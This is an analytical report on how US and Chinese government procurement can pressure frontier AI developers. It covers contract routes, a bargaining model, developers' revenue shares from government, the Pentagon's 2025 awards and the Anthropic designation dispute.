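# Government procurement as a lever over frontier AI developers in the United States and China

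## How a government's purchases can influence an AI developer

Government procurement is the buying of goods and services by government bodies, together with the rules on who may sell to them and on what terms. It has long covered roads, medicines, office furniture and weapons, and now also covers frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems that companies train. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) made agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In China, local governments and state enterprises, which the central or a local government owns or controls, adopted the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each government is now a customer of AI developers and can attach conditions to its purchases if it wants to change their conduct.

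### Buying compared with regulating, funding and owning

A government can change how a company behaves by making a rule, which binds every company in its scope whether or not that company sells to the state. China did this in March 2022 with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, after which platforms added a way for users to turn recommendations off, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. A government can also hand out money. Chinese provinces and cities competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. A third option is to become an owner. Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and state entities took board seats at some leading companies during the technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

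In procurement, the state pays for something it intends to use, the seller can decline, and the terms bind only the parties that signed. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls the American practice of setting rules for military AI through such contracts "regulation by contract". She considers it a poor substitute for legislation because a contract involves no public deliberation and the parties can rewrite it at any time.

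In practice the categories overlap. Under an agreement to build a prototype, the government pays for a product that does not exist yet, which is close to a subsidy. When a Chinese state enterprise buys a model, the state is both owner and customer.

### Four channels of influence

A government's purchases most obviously influence an AI developer by providing income, and the strength of that influence depends on the developer's other customers. *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts*, published by NCMA, the professional association of US contract managers, reports a survey of 111 AI firms. Half earned less than 30% of their revenue from Pentagon contracts, while a quarter earned 70% or more. About 84% of the firms were small businesses by the Pentagon's definition. A frontier developer that sells to consumers and companies worldwide depends far less on any one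 buyer.

A government can influence a developer most directly through contract terms, which can specify the conduct it wants. AI developers publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with their models. A government may instead ask for an any-lawful-use term, which lets it use the model for every lawful purpose regardless of the developer's policy. Under ordinary federal contracts, the US government also has powers that private customers lack. Tillipman explains that it can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work, and that a contractor that objects must usually keep performing and seek compensation later. But the developer is not always the contractor. When an integrator such as Palantir builds the model into a larger system, the integrator's commercial agreement with the developer may determine what the developer can forbid.

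When a government excludes an AI developer's products, it can also create problems for many of the developer's other customers. Any buyer can end a contract or invite new bids, and according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the Pentagon could have done either in its dispute with Anthropic over usage limits. It instead chose a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

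Finally, a government purchase can act as an endorsement or give a developer access to more buyers. A bank may infer from a sale to the Pentagon that a model has passed a demanding inspection, and an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, gives a developer access to every agency at once. Axios' *AI+ Government* claims more broadly that because the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer, its requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems. This is plausible, but nobody has quantified the effect.

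### A bargaining condition

Suppose a government asks a developer to accept a term, for instance to drop a restriction from its usage policy. Let G be the government income that depends on the answer. Let S be the other business the developer would lose by refusing, either because exclusion drives customers away or because an endorsement never comes. Let C be the cost of complying: customers who leave in protest, staff who resign, engineering work, and the value that the company's leaders place on any safety commitment they would have to abandon. The developer accepts when

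G + S > C

All three are expectations about the same period. Strictly they should measure profit, because a customer who leaves also stops costing money to serve.

A hypothetical developer makes $100 million a year from government business, so G is 100. Complying would cost it the equivalent of $400 million a year: $150 million in lost customers, $100 million in departing staff, $50 million in engineering, and $100 million that its leaders assign to the harm of breaking a commitment. If it would lose only the government contract by refusing, S is zero. The developer then refuses, because 100 is less than 400.

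Now the government threatens to bar its contractors from using the developer's models. Those contractors bring in $1 billion a year, and the developer expects to lose 40% of that, so S is 400. The left side comes to 500, and the developer accepts. The government has offered no more money, and four-fifths of the pressure comes from the developer's sales to other customers. If the developer then learns that a court has an even chance of blocking the ban before it does any damage, S falls to 200, the left side falls to 300, and refusing is again more profitable.

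Real values of S are hard to find. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a lawyer for Anthropic told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts after the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic was seeking relief from that court, so it had a strong incentive to stress the damage, and a request to pause is not yet lost revenue. Still, the customers ranged from drug companies to financial technology firms, and a spread like that makes S large.

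Developers also face real losses from complying (C). According to Tillipman, when OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the designation, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Anthropic's Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The boycott affected both sides of the inequality by raising C for OpenAI and offsetting some of the business that Anthropic lost by refusing. C also includes the harm of breaking commitments, which has no market price. For leaders who would not cross a line for any amount of money, that harm is unlimited, and no purchase will change their decision.

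Whether a government's threat is believable also depends on its own position. A buyer that cannot do without a product will hesitate to ban it. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The buyer has more leverage when competitors are willing to meet its terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he assumed that xAI would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

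### How the United States buys

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general rules for contracts. Civilian agencies can write their own contracts under it or order from the GSA's catalogue of preapproved vendors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a push toward the catalogue. The GSA launched a government-wide buying strategy called OneGov in April 2025. In July, the White House told agencies to consolidate their common purchases through the GSA, and in August the GSA reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Consolidation makes each negotiation more important to a developer, because it settles the terms for many buyers.

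The procurement route also determines whose terms of use apply initially. Tillipman describes the routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026).

| Route | Starting terms of use | Room to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase under the FAR | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | The agency can ask for more, but the vendor must agree |
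| AI feature added to an existing software license | The terms of the existing license | Very little without reopening the whole deal |
| Order from the GSA's catalogue | Whatever the GSA negotiated | Very little for the ordering agency |
| Negotiated contract under the FAR | Terms written for the purchase | Wide, but the process is slow |
| Other transaction agreement | No default | Whatever the two sides can agree |

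A restriction on government use is therefore the default when the American government makes an ordinary commercial purchase. To remove it, the government has to negotiate its removal or change the standard terms for everyone.

The Pentagon favors the last route in the table, the other transaction agreement, which is a flexible contract form exempt from the FAR. Congress first let the Pentagon use it in 1989, for research projects at the department's advanced research agency. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that a project using one to build a prototype must meet at least one of four conditions: a nontraditional company (one that does not usually work under full defense contracting rules) or a nonprofit research institution takes part; all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional companies; government and industry share the cost; or a senior official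 approves it for exceptional reasons. These conditions are easy for an AI developer to meet, and even Microsoft counts as nontraditional in GAO's figures.

The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for the department's main software purchasing process. If a company wins a prototype agreement through competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give it the production work without another competition, so a modest first award may be worth much more than its face value. The parties also have to write their own dispute procedure, because the statute that governs disputes over ordinary federal contracts does not apply.

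A contract's ceiling is the most it can pay out, and the money an agency commits (in federal language, obligates) may be a small part of that. GAO describes an Army agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $21.9 billion. The Army later cut the program back and had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025. AI contracts as a group show a similar gap. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026) collected 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Pentagon accounted for 98.9%, and agencies had committed $7.2 billion, or about 8%. A keyword search includes much besides frontier models and misses contracts that do not use the word, so the total is a poor guide to what any developer earns, and the ratio is more useful. The July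 2025 agreements with the four AI companies had ceilings of $200 million each, but the G in a developer's calculation is what it expects to be paid, which may be well below that.

### How China buys

China's Government Procurement Law applies when government departments, public institutions and public organizations spend budget money on items in an official catalogue or above set thresholds. The law explicitly makes purchasing a policy tool, according to the text in *Government Procurement Law (Chinese and English Text)* (2002), published by CECC, a US commission that monitors China. Article 9 directs purchasing toward the state's economic and social goals. Article 10 requires buyers to choose domestic goods and services unless what they need is unavailable in China on reasonable terms, is for use abroad, or falls under an exception in another law. Trivium China's *Legislature seeks input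 on Government Procurement Law* (2026) puts this market at more than RMB 3 trillion a year. Rules from September 2025 give qualifying domestic products a 20% advantage when buyers compare prices. China's Xinchuang program, which replaces foreign information technology in government and state enterprises, also favors domestic products.

State enterprises fall outside the Government Procurement Law. Djaghe's *China's legislature takes up revisions of government procurement laws* (2026) calls the separate Bidding Law the de facto law for their purchasing, but that law applies only to certain kinds of project, whoever the buyer is. Article 3, in Asia Society's *Bidding Law of the People's Republic of China* (1999), requires tenders for construction projects, including those that use state funds, and for the important equipment and materials that go with them. A state enterprise that picks a domestic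 AI model may therefore be following its owner's instructions more than any procurement statute. A 2022 draft would have brought public-service enterprises under the Government Procurement Law, and the law firm CMS expected these to include companies such as State Grid and China Telecom. The 2026 draft dropped the category, and the US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2026) has asked the legislature to restore it.

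Military purchasing has its own rules, which the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), issues separately.

China is revising both civilian laws. NPC Observer's *Government Procurement Law Draft Revision* (2026) shows that the new Article 5 would require purchasing to carry out the Communist Party's policies and decisions as well as the state's, and would add support for technological innovation to the goals. The bidding draft would require buyers to publish their main reasons for choosing the winner of a mandatory tender, according to Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026), which would make Chinese purchasing much easier to study. The legislature gave both drafts a first reading on June 23, 2026. Djaghe expected it to pass them by the end of the year, but Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear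 reports on bill deliberations* (2026) named neither among the bills under discussion on November 4.

### What would count as influence

A government's buying power could change a frontier developer's priorities, security practices, and safety behavior. Priorities include which models and products the developer builds and where it puts its staff and computing power. Security practices cover how it protects its models and its customers' data, where the models run, and who may work on them. Safety behavior means the limits on what its models may do, whether set by a usage policy, the model's trained refusals, or filters that monitor how people use it.

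A signed contract is weak evidence for any of these, because it shows only that the developer agreed to the wording. OpenAI, for example, agreed to an all-lawful-purposes standard and says it kept full discretion over the filters and monitoring around its models. Tillipman notes that the published text does not settle which would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use. Showing that safety behavior changed would require evidence that the developer removed a filter, trained away a refusal or rewrote a policy.

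It is harder to establish what a developer would have done without the government's business. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its contracting rules. A company that already wants the work needs no pressure to build for it. Banks and hospitals also pay for strong security, so a developer may add a new safeguard for reasons unrelated to government purchases. The effect of purchasing is even harder to isolate in China, because regulators impose content rules on public AI services regardless of who buys them. A model that avoids politically sensitive answers would probably do so even if no ministry had bought it. Public opinion can also change a contract's terms.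 OpenAI tightened the surveillance language in its Pentagon agreement within days of signing, and Tillipman attributes the change to the backlash from employees and users.

Convincing evidence of influence would be a change that follows a specific government demand, matches what was demanded, and requires the developer to give up something it had previously refused to give up. The evidence is stronger if rivals that faced no such demand did not make the same change, or if the developer kept its old practice in the products it sells to everyone else. A refusal is also informative, especially when the developer loses a lot by refusing, because it sets a lower bound on C. Influence is most likely to go unnoticed when a company gives way before anyone asks. According to the Oxford comment, Anthropic's treatment might have a chilling effect across the industry. A developer that raised its own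 estimate of S after seeing a competitor excluded could quietly drop a restriction, with no demand on record to explain the change.

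## How much of developers' revenue comes from government

The largest American AI developers probably get no more than a few percent of their revenue from government. Chinese developers are much smaller, so a contract of the same size would make up a far larger share of their revenue. Until recently, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers, an arrangement that suits government buyers. Few developers in either country publish their sales to government, so estimates of the share have to rely on court filings, contract ceilings and accounts that don't report government customers separately.

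### Anthropic

Anthropic's public-sector business is the best documented, because the company had to describe it in court when it sued over its supply-chain-risk designation in March 2026. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected more than half a billion dollars of annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts expected to continue) from these customers in 2026, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The business quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The court also cites a projection of "several hundred million dollars" from before the start of the year, which may be the same forecast in vaguer words or an earlier, lower one.

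Ramasamy expected to lose more than $150 million of recurring revenue immediately from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Subtracting that from the forecast leaves about $350 million, a rough calculation from two rounded numbers. He warned that the public-sector business could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties.

The forecast's share of Anthropic's total revenue depends heavily on the month chosen, because that revenue was growing so fast. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of February that the company was on track for at least $18 billion in 2026, which makes $500 million about 2.8% of the total. Days later, annualized revenue had passed $19 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*, and the share was 2.6%. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile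 *Anthropic* that annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. If public-sector sales had reached the forecast and stayed there, they would by then have been 0.6% of the total.

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. Sacra's summary of the filing and its first amendment gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, broken down by customer size and pricing type, with no separate figure for government. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and American accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer for this test, so direct federal sales were no more than about $3.3 billion in that period. This limit is loose, at more than six times the March forecast for a full year, and it doesn't cover sales that reach agencies through another company.

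In the same filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who were violating its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of its nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is over three times what it had expected to earn from the public sector in a year. It also estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Anthropic could absorb that reduction in three months, so it doesn't need the Pentagon's money to stay in business.

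### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Neither OpenAI nor Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its government sales; Alphabet reports cloud computing as a whole. But the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements indicate how much one large contract could be worth to each developer. Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, so the $200 million ceiling comes to at most $100 million a year if spread evenly.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. $100 million is about 0.2% of that, and even the full $200 million, if OpenAI could collect it in one year, would be about 0.4%.

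The same sum was a larger share of OpenAI's revenue when the Pentagon made the award. CNBC reported annualized revenue of about $10 billion in June 2025, which puts the share at 1%. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and capefearadvisors cited in the newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Because OpenAI grew, the unchanged contract's share of its revenue fell by four-fifths in about a year and a half.

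| Developer | Revenue used | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion (annualized) | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, full year 2025 | $13.07 billion | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $50 billion (annualized) | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $80 billion (annualized) | 0.1% |
| Alphabet, full year 2024 | $350 billion | 0.03% |
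| xAI, third quarter of 2025 | $0.43 billion (annualized) | 23% |

xAI is the exception. Bloomberg reported that it had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, so a contract that Alphabet would hardly notice could have provided almost a quarter of xAI's sales. That percentage probably didn't last, because xAI's revenue was close to doubling from one quarter to the next. Since then xAI has become part of SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA. Its owner now has a large government business to protect that has nothing to do with language models.

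Each of these percentages covers only one agreement, and a developer may also sell to civilian agencies, American states and foreign governments. But the government may pay far less than an agreement's ceiling. If the Pentagon paid 8% of the ceiling, the share Denford and colleagues found across federal AI contracts, OpenAI would receive $8 million a year, or less than 0.02% of its current revenue.

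The same data suggest roughly how large the true share could be. Federal commitments to identifiable AI contracts of every kind averaged a little under $3 billion a year, and the government would have to spend $2.5 billion of that on OpenAI to provide even 5% of the company's revenue. The data miss some purchases, and spending has probably risen since March 2026, but a share well above 5% would still be surprising.

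### Sales that pass through other companies

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, months before the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic itself, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. When an agency buys through an integrator such as Palantir, the integrator pays the developer, which can record the income as an ordinary commercial sale.

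Suppose an agency pays an integrator $10 million for a system that sorts intelligence reports. The integrator runs the model on a cloud service and pays the cloud company $2 million for it, of which $1.5 million goes to the developer. A federal spending database would list $10 million under the integrator's name, and counting all of it as the developer's government income would overstate that income almost sevenfold. The developer's accounts would show $1.5 million from a cloud company, with nothing to identify it as government money.

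Government money that reaches Anthropic through other companies could be a significant part of its revenue. Sacra lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the cloud companies that sell access to Claude, and reports that the consulting firms Deloitte and PwC have adopted it. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If cloud companies are among those five, some of that money originally came from public agencies, though Anthropic may not know how much. According to the court record, one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract was using Claude in a project for the US Food and Drug Administration.

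Contractors also use models as tools for their own work. A company writing software for a weapons system may pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as it pays for laptops. The Pentagon's lawyer agreed in court that a contractor could do this under a general license without breaching the designation, even for a national security system. Public money then pays for part of the license, although no official ordered Claude.

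Which revenue counts as coming from government depends on the purpose. An auditor might include only direct contracts. For judging leverage, the relevant revenue is whatever the government can cut off, which depends on its legal powers and on how nervous its contractors are.

Revenue can also understate how heavily the government uses a developer's models. During the dispute in March 2026, Anthropic offered to keep supplying the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "at nominal cost". At that price, a military command could depend on the service every day and add almost nothing to the developer's sales.

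### Zhipu and other Chinese developers

Zhipu, a spinoff from Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the Chinese developer whose accounts show the most about sources of revenue. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Zhipu had revenue of $42 million in 2024 and that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 set off a wave of interest in AI among city governments and businesses. Mo and Chen (2026), in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, reported that revenue from Zhipu's on-premise business, which installs models on clients' own servers, more than doubled in 2025 to 533.9 million yuan ($77.3 million). That was roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue.

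On-premise installation appeals to governments because their data never leaves the building. *Zhipu AI and MiniMax Post 131.9% and 159% Revenue Growth*, from gentic.news, names government and large corporate clients as the buyers with the strongest reasons to want it. But Zhipu reports the revenue by product rather than by type of customer, and a ministry, a state-owned bank and a private manufacturer can all choose the same installation, even though they buy under very different rules. The three-quarters on-premise share is therefore a poor estimate of Zhipu's sales to government bodies, which may have been far lower.

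In 2026 the pattern reversed. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 953.9 million yuan, five times the figure for the same months of 2025. The 2025 amounts in the table are calculated from the growth rates that Bamboo Works, a news service that covers Chinese companies listed abroad, reports for the lines of business.

| Zhipu's revenue, in yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
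|---|---|---|
| Online platform and API (customers pay per use) | about 29 million (15%) | 825 million (86.5%) |
| Agents for enterprises | about 14 million (7%) | 55.6 million (6%) |
| General-purpose models for enterprises | about 148 million (77%) | 67 million (7%) |

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that runs on the developer's servers. Zhipu's API revenue grew to about 28 times its earlier level, with programming as a main use, while its two enterprise lines together shrank by about a quarter. Caixin Global (2026) also attributed the company's growth to a sharp shift toward cloud services. Some public bodies surely use the API, so the state's share of revenue may not have fallen as steeply as the on-premise share. But most of Zhipu's growth now comes from customers other than city governments, largely programmers and the companies that employ them.

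MiniMax, which also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, has not depended much on the Chinese state. It sells chat and video apps to consumers as well as enterprise services. According to its prospectus, more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, so public and private customers in the mainland together accounted for less than 30%.

China's older AI companies did more business with government. SenseTime, which began in facial recognition, earned 45.6% of its 2021 revenue from its Smart City business, which sold mainly to city authorities. In 2022, Smart City revenue fell by about half, to 28.8% of a smaller total, and the company later turned to generative AI. iFlytek, a speech and language company with revenue of about 23 billion yuan in 2024, supplies schools, hospitals and courts. Its annual reports divide revenue mainly by product, so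 they don't show how much comes from public institutions. DeepSeek is privately held and publishes no accounts. Its models are open-weight, so a city government can run one without paying the company.

Chinese developers are smaller than American ones, which makes them more sensitive to any one buyer. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 annualizes to about $276 million at the exchange rate Mo and Chen used. A contract worth $100 million a year would be 36% of that, compared with 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue. The same contract would have nearly matched Zhipu's revenue in 2025. A Chinese ministry or state enterprise could therefore become an important customer by spending an amount that would barely change an American developer's revenue, although Zhipu's growth is also reducing its sensitivity.

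### From revenue to leverage

Palantir got about 55% of its 2024 revenue from government customers, so losing them would threaten the whole company. A quarter of the AI firms in the NCMA survey relied on the Pentagon even more heavily. A company this dependent can't walk away as Anthropic did, though it can still bargain if its product is hard to replace.

In the bargaining condition G + S > C, these shares measure only G, the government income at stake, and not S, the other business that a developer would lose by refusing. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated both kinds of loss in a court declaration quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court; CFO Krishna Rao says*. If customers thought the government had banned Claude only in work for the Pentagon, he estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they feared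 losing federal contracts over any dealings with Anthropic, he expected the company to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers. Weighing how likely customers were to take the broader view, he put the possible loss across the company at "multiple billions of dollars".

Rao did not give an exact figure for the loss. A loss of $2 billion would be 11% of the $18 billion in revenue that Anthropic then expected for the year, and four times its whole public-sector forecast. The pressure on Anthropic was much greater than government's 2.8% share of expected revenue alone would suggest.

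Rao's estimate was also a forecast, made while he was asking a judge for urgent relief. Anthropic's revenue then grew rapidly, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra. This growth is weak evidence that the threat was empty, because the court blocked the government's measures on March 26, less than a month after they began. It does show how quickly a threatened loss can shrink relative to revenue, since a $2 billion loss would be 2.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October.

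Investors were another source of pressure in March. Rao told the court that Anthropic had earned about $5 billion in its history, had raised more than $60 billion, and could not yet pay for its own computing. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that the money came from more than 200 investors and that half of it had arrived the month before. A developer that has to raise billions every few months depends on its backers' confidence, even if it sells little to the government.

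By autumn that pressure had eased. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its operations were also bringing in more cash than they used. But it had committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and other obligations over the following two decades, so it will still need lenders and shareholders who believe it can keep growing.

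A government can also do far more to a developer than stop buying from it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Until the government lifted the restrictions, they affected all revenue from both models, including revenue from customers with no connection to the state. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, regardless of how the litigation ended.

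Government's share of developers' revenue probably understates its leverage over them more in China than in the United States. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, so it needs investors even more than customers, and its backers include funds owned by Chinese cities. The state also decides which AI services can be offered to the public. Even if Zhipu stopped selling to government bodies, it would still have strong reasons to do what officials wanted.

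## The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes using frontier AI. On July 14 it announced agreements with the same ceiling with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 to unify its scattered AI efforts. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), the office still had important vacancies after the change of administration, and there were rumors that the Pentagon would cut it or merge it with another office. But it had experience with generative AI, having run a task force that studied the technology for almost 18 months and cautiously approved its use in December 2024.

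### What the Pentagon ordered and what it paid

The CDAO used prototype other transaction agreements for all four awards. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI would develop prototypes for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where enterprise means ordinary office work. The July notices use nearly the same words. The CDAO's own announcement (2025) is slightly more specific and says it wanted "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. For example, it might read a travel request, look up the rules and fill in the form.

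The companies described different kinds of work. OpenAI (2025) mentioned health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. Anthropic planned to adapt prototypes to the Pentagon's data and help the Pentagon anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Google offered its AI chips, cloud and software for running agents (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*).

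The Pentagon committed very little money at the start. It obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, and the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives exactly the same figure for each of the other three agreements. That makes just under $8 million in total, or 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. At its revenue at the time, OpenAI earned that much in less than two hours. (The July notice never mentions xAI. It names Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably the entity that signed for xAI.)

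HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record, shows that the Pentagon had committed only $2.0 million to OpenAI by the end of March 2026. It had also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. This suggests that OpenAI's award is not paying out more of its ceiling than the usual Pentagon technology contract, as Breaking Defense initially thought it might because the notice gave a completion date only a year away. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, the records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase, also show $2.0 million each, but they were last updated in August 2025.

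These records cover only the original agreements. The Pentagon may have paid the same companies through other contracts, through integrators or from classified budgets, so $2 million isn't an estimate of its total spending on any developer's models. But the figure suggests that the ceiling was a poor guide to how much the companies would earn from the prototype work. Anthropic won't collect the rest of its $200 million because the Pentagon cancelled the agreement in February 2026, as Fortune reported.

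The Pentagon announced the awards without publishing the agreements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), published more than a year after the awards, draws on records the outlet had to sue to obtain.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest known deployment of these companies' models is GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The later dispute over usage limits kept Claude out, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all authorized to handle sensitive but unclassified data.

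Use of the portal grew quickly. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Only about 80,000 had been using the technology when the second Trump administration took office, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the Pentagon's top AI officer. That weekly count is higher than Mazol's count of everyone who had ever used the portal, so his figure was probably out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

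It isn't clear that the 2025 agreements pay for any of this. They were for prototypes, whereas GenAI.mil offers versions of finished products. The CDAO also had other ways to supply models before the awards, including an Army workspace and Maven Smart System, a military data platform. For a developer, though, the portal may be worth more than the prototype work because it makes a product available to 3 million workers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

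The portal could eventually give the Pentagon more say over what developers build. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in September that he was worried about a shortage of computing capacity and wanted models sized to each task, to reduce the cost of running them. This was not yet a purchasing requirement, but if the Pentagon made it one, developers would have a reason to put more effort into small, cheap models.

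### Which changes came before the awards

Three of the four developers had already loosened their rules on military work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed its usage policy's outright ban on military uses and kept a narrower ban on developing or using weapons. In June 2024, Anthropic introduced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for purposes such as analyzing foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited weapons design. After its employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

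| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its blanket ban on military uses |
| June 2024 | Anthropic introduces exceptions for government users |
| November 2024 | US defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude through Palantir |
| January 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov, a version for public agencies |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance |
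| June 2025 | Anthropic introduces its Claude Gov models; OpenAI wins its award and launches OpenAI for Government |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI win their awards; xAI launches xAI for Government |

Most of the government products also predated the awards. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov the month before its award, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*, and its earliest federal deployments were more than a year old by then. Google already worked with the Navy and the Air Force, and was cleared to run a disconnected version of its cloud with top secret data. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) notes that Microsoft's cloud was approved to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level months before OpenAI's own award.

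OpenAI announced OpenAI for Government on the same day as the award, but the initiative mostly brought together existing work for NASA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and others. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* described the company as formalizing work already under way.

The strongest evidence that an award changed a company's plans comes from xAI, which had much less government business to build on. On the day of its award, xAI (2025) announced a line of government products, promised custom models for national security customers and support from engineers with security clearances, and advertised for more staff. But the company must have planned the launch before that day, and it entered the GSA's catalogue at the same time. The new product line is therefore better evidence that xAI wanted government sales in general than that this agreement changed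 its plans.

xAI later moved much further into military work. In February 2026 it and SpaceX were competing in a Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs both companies, had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people". This is a real change of direction, but the contest was a separate purchase, and SpaceX already had a defense business.

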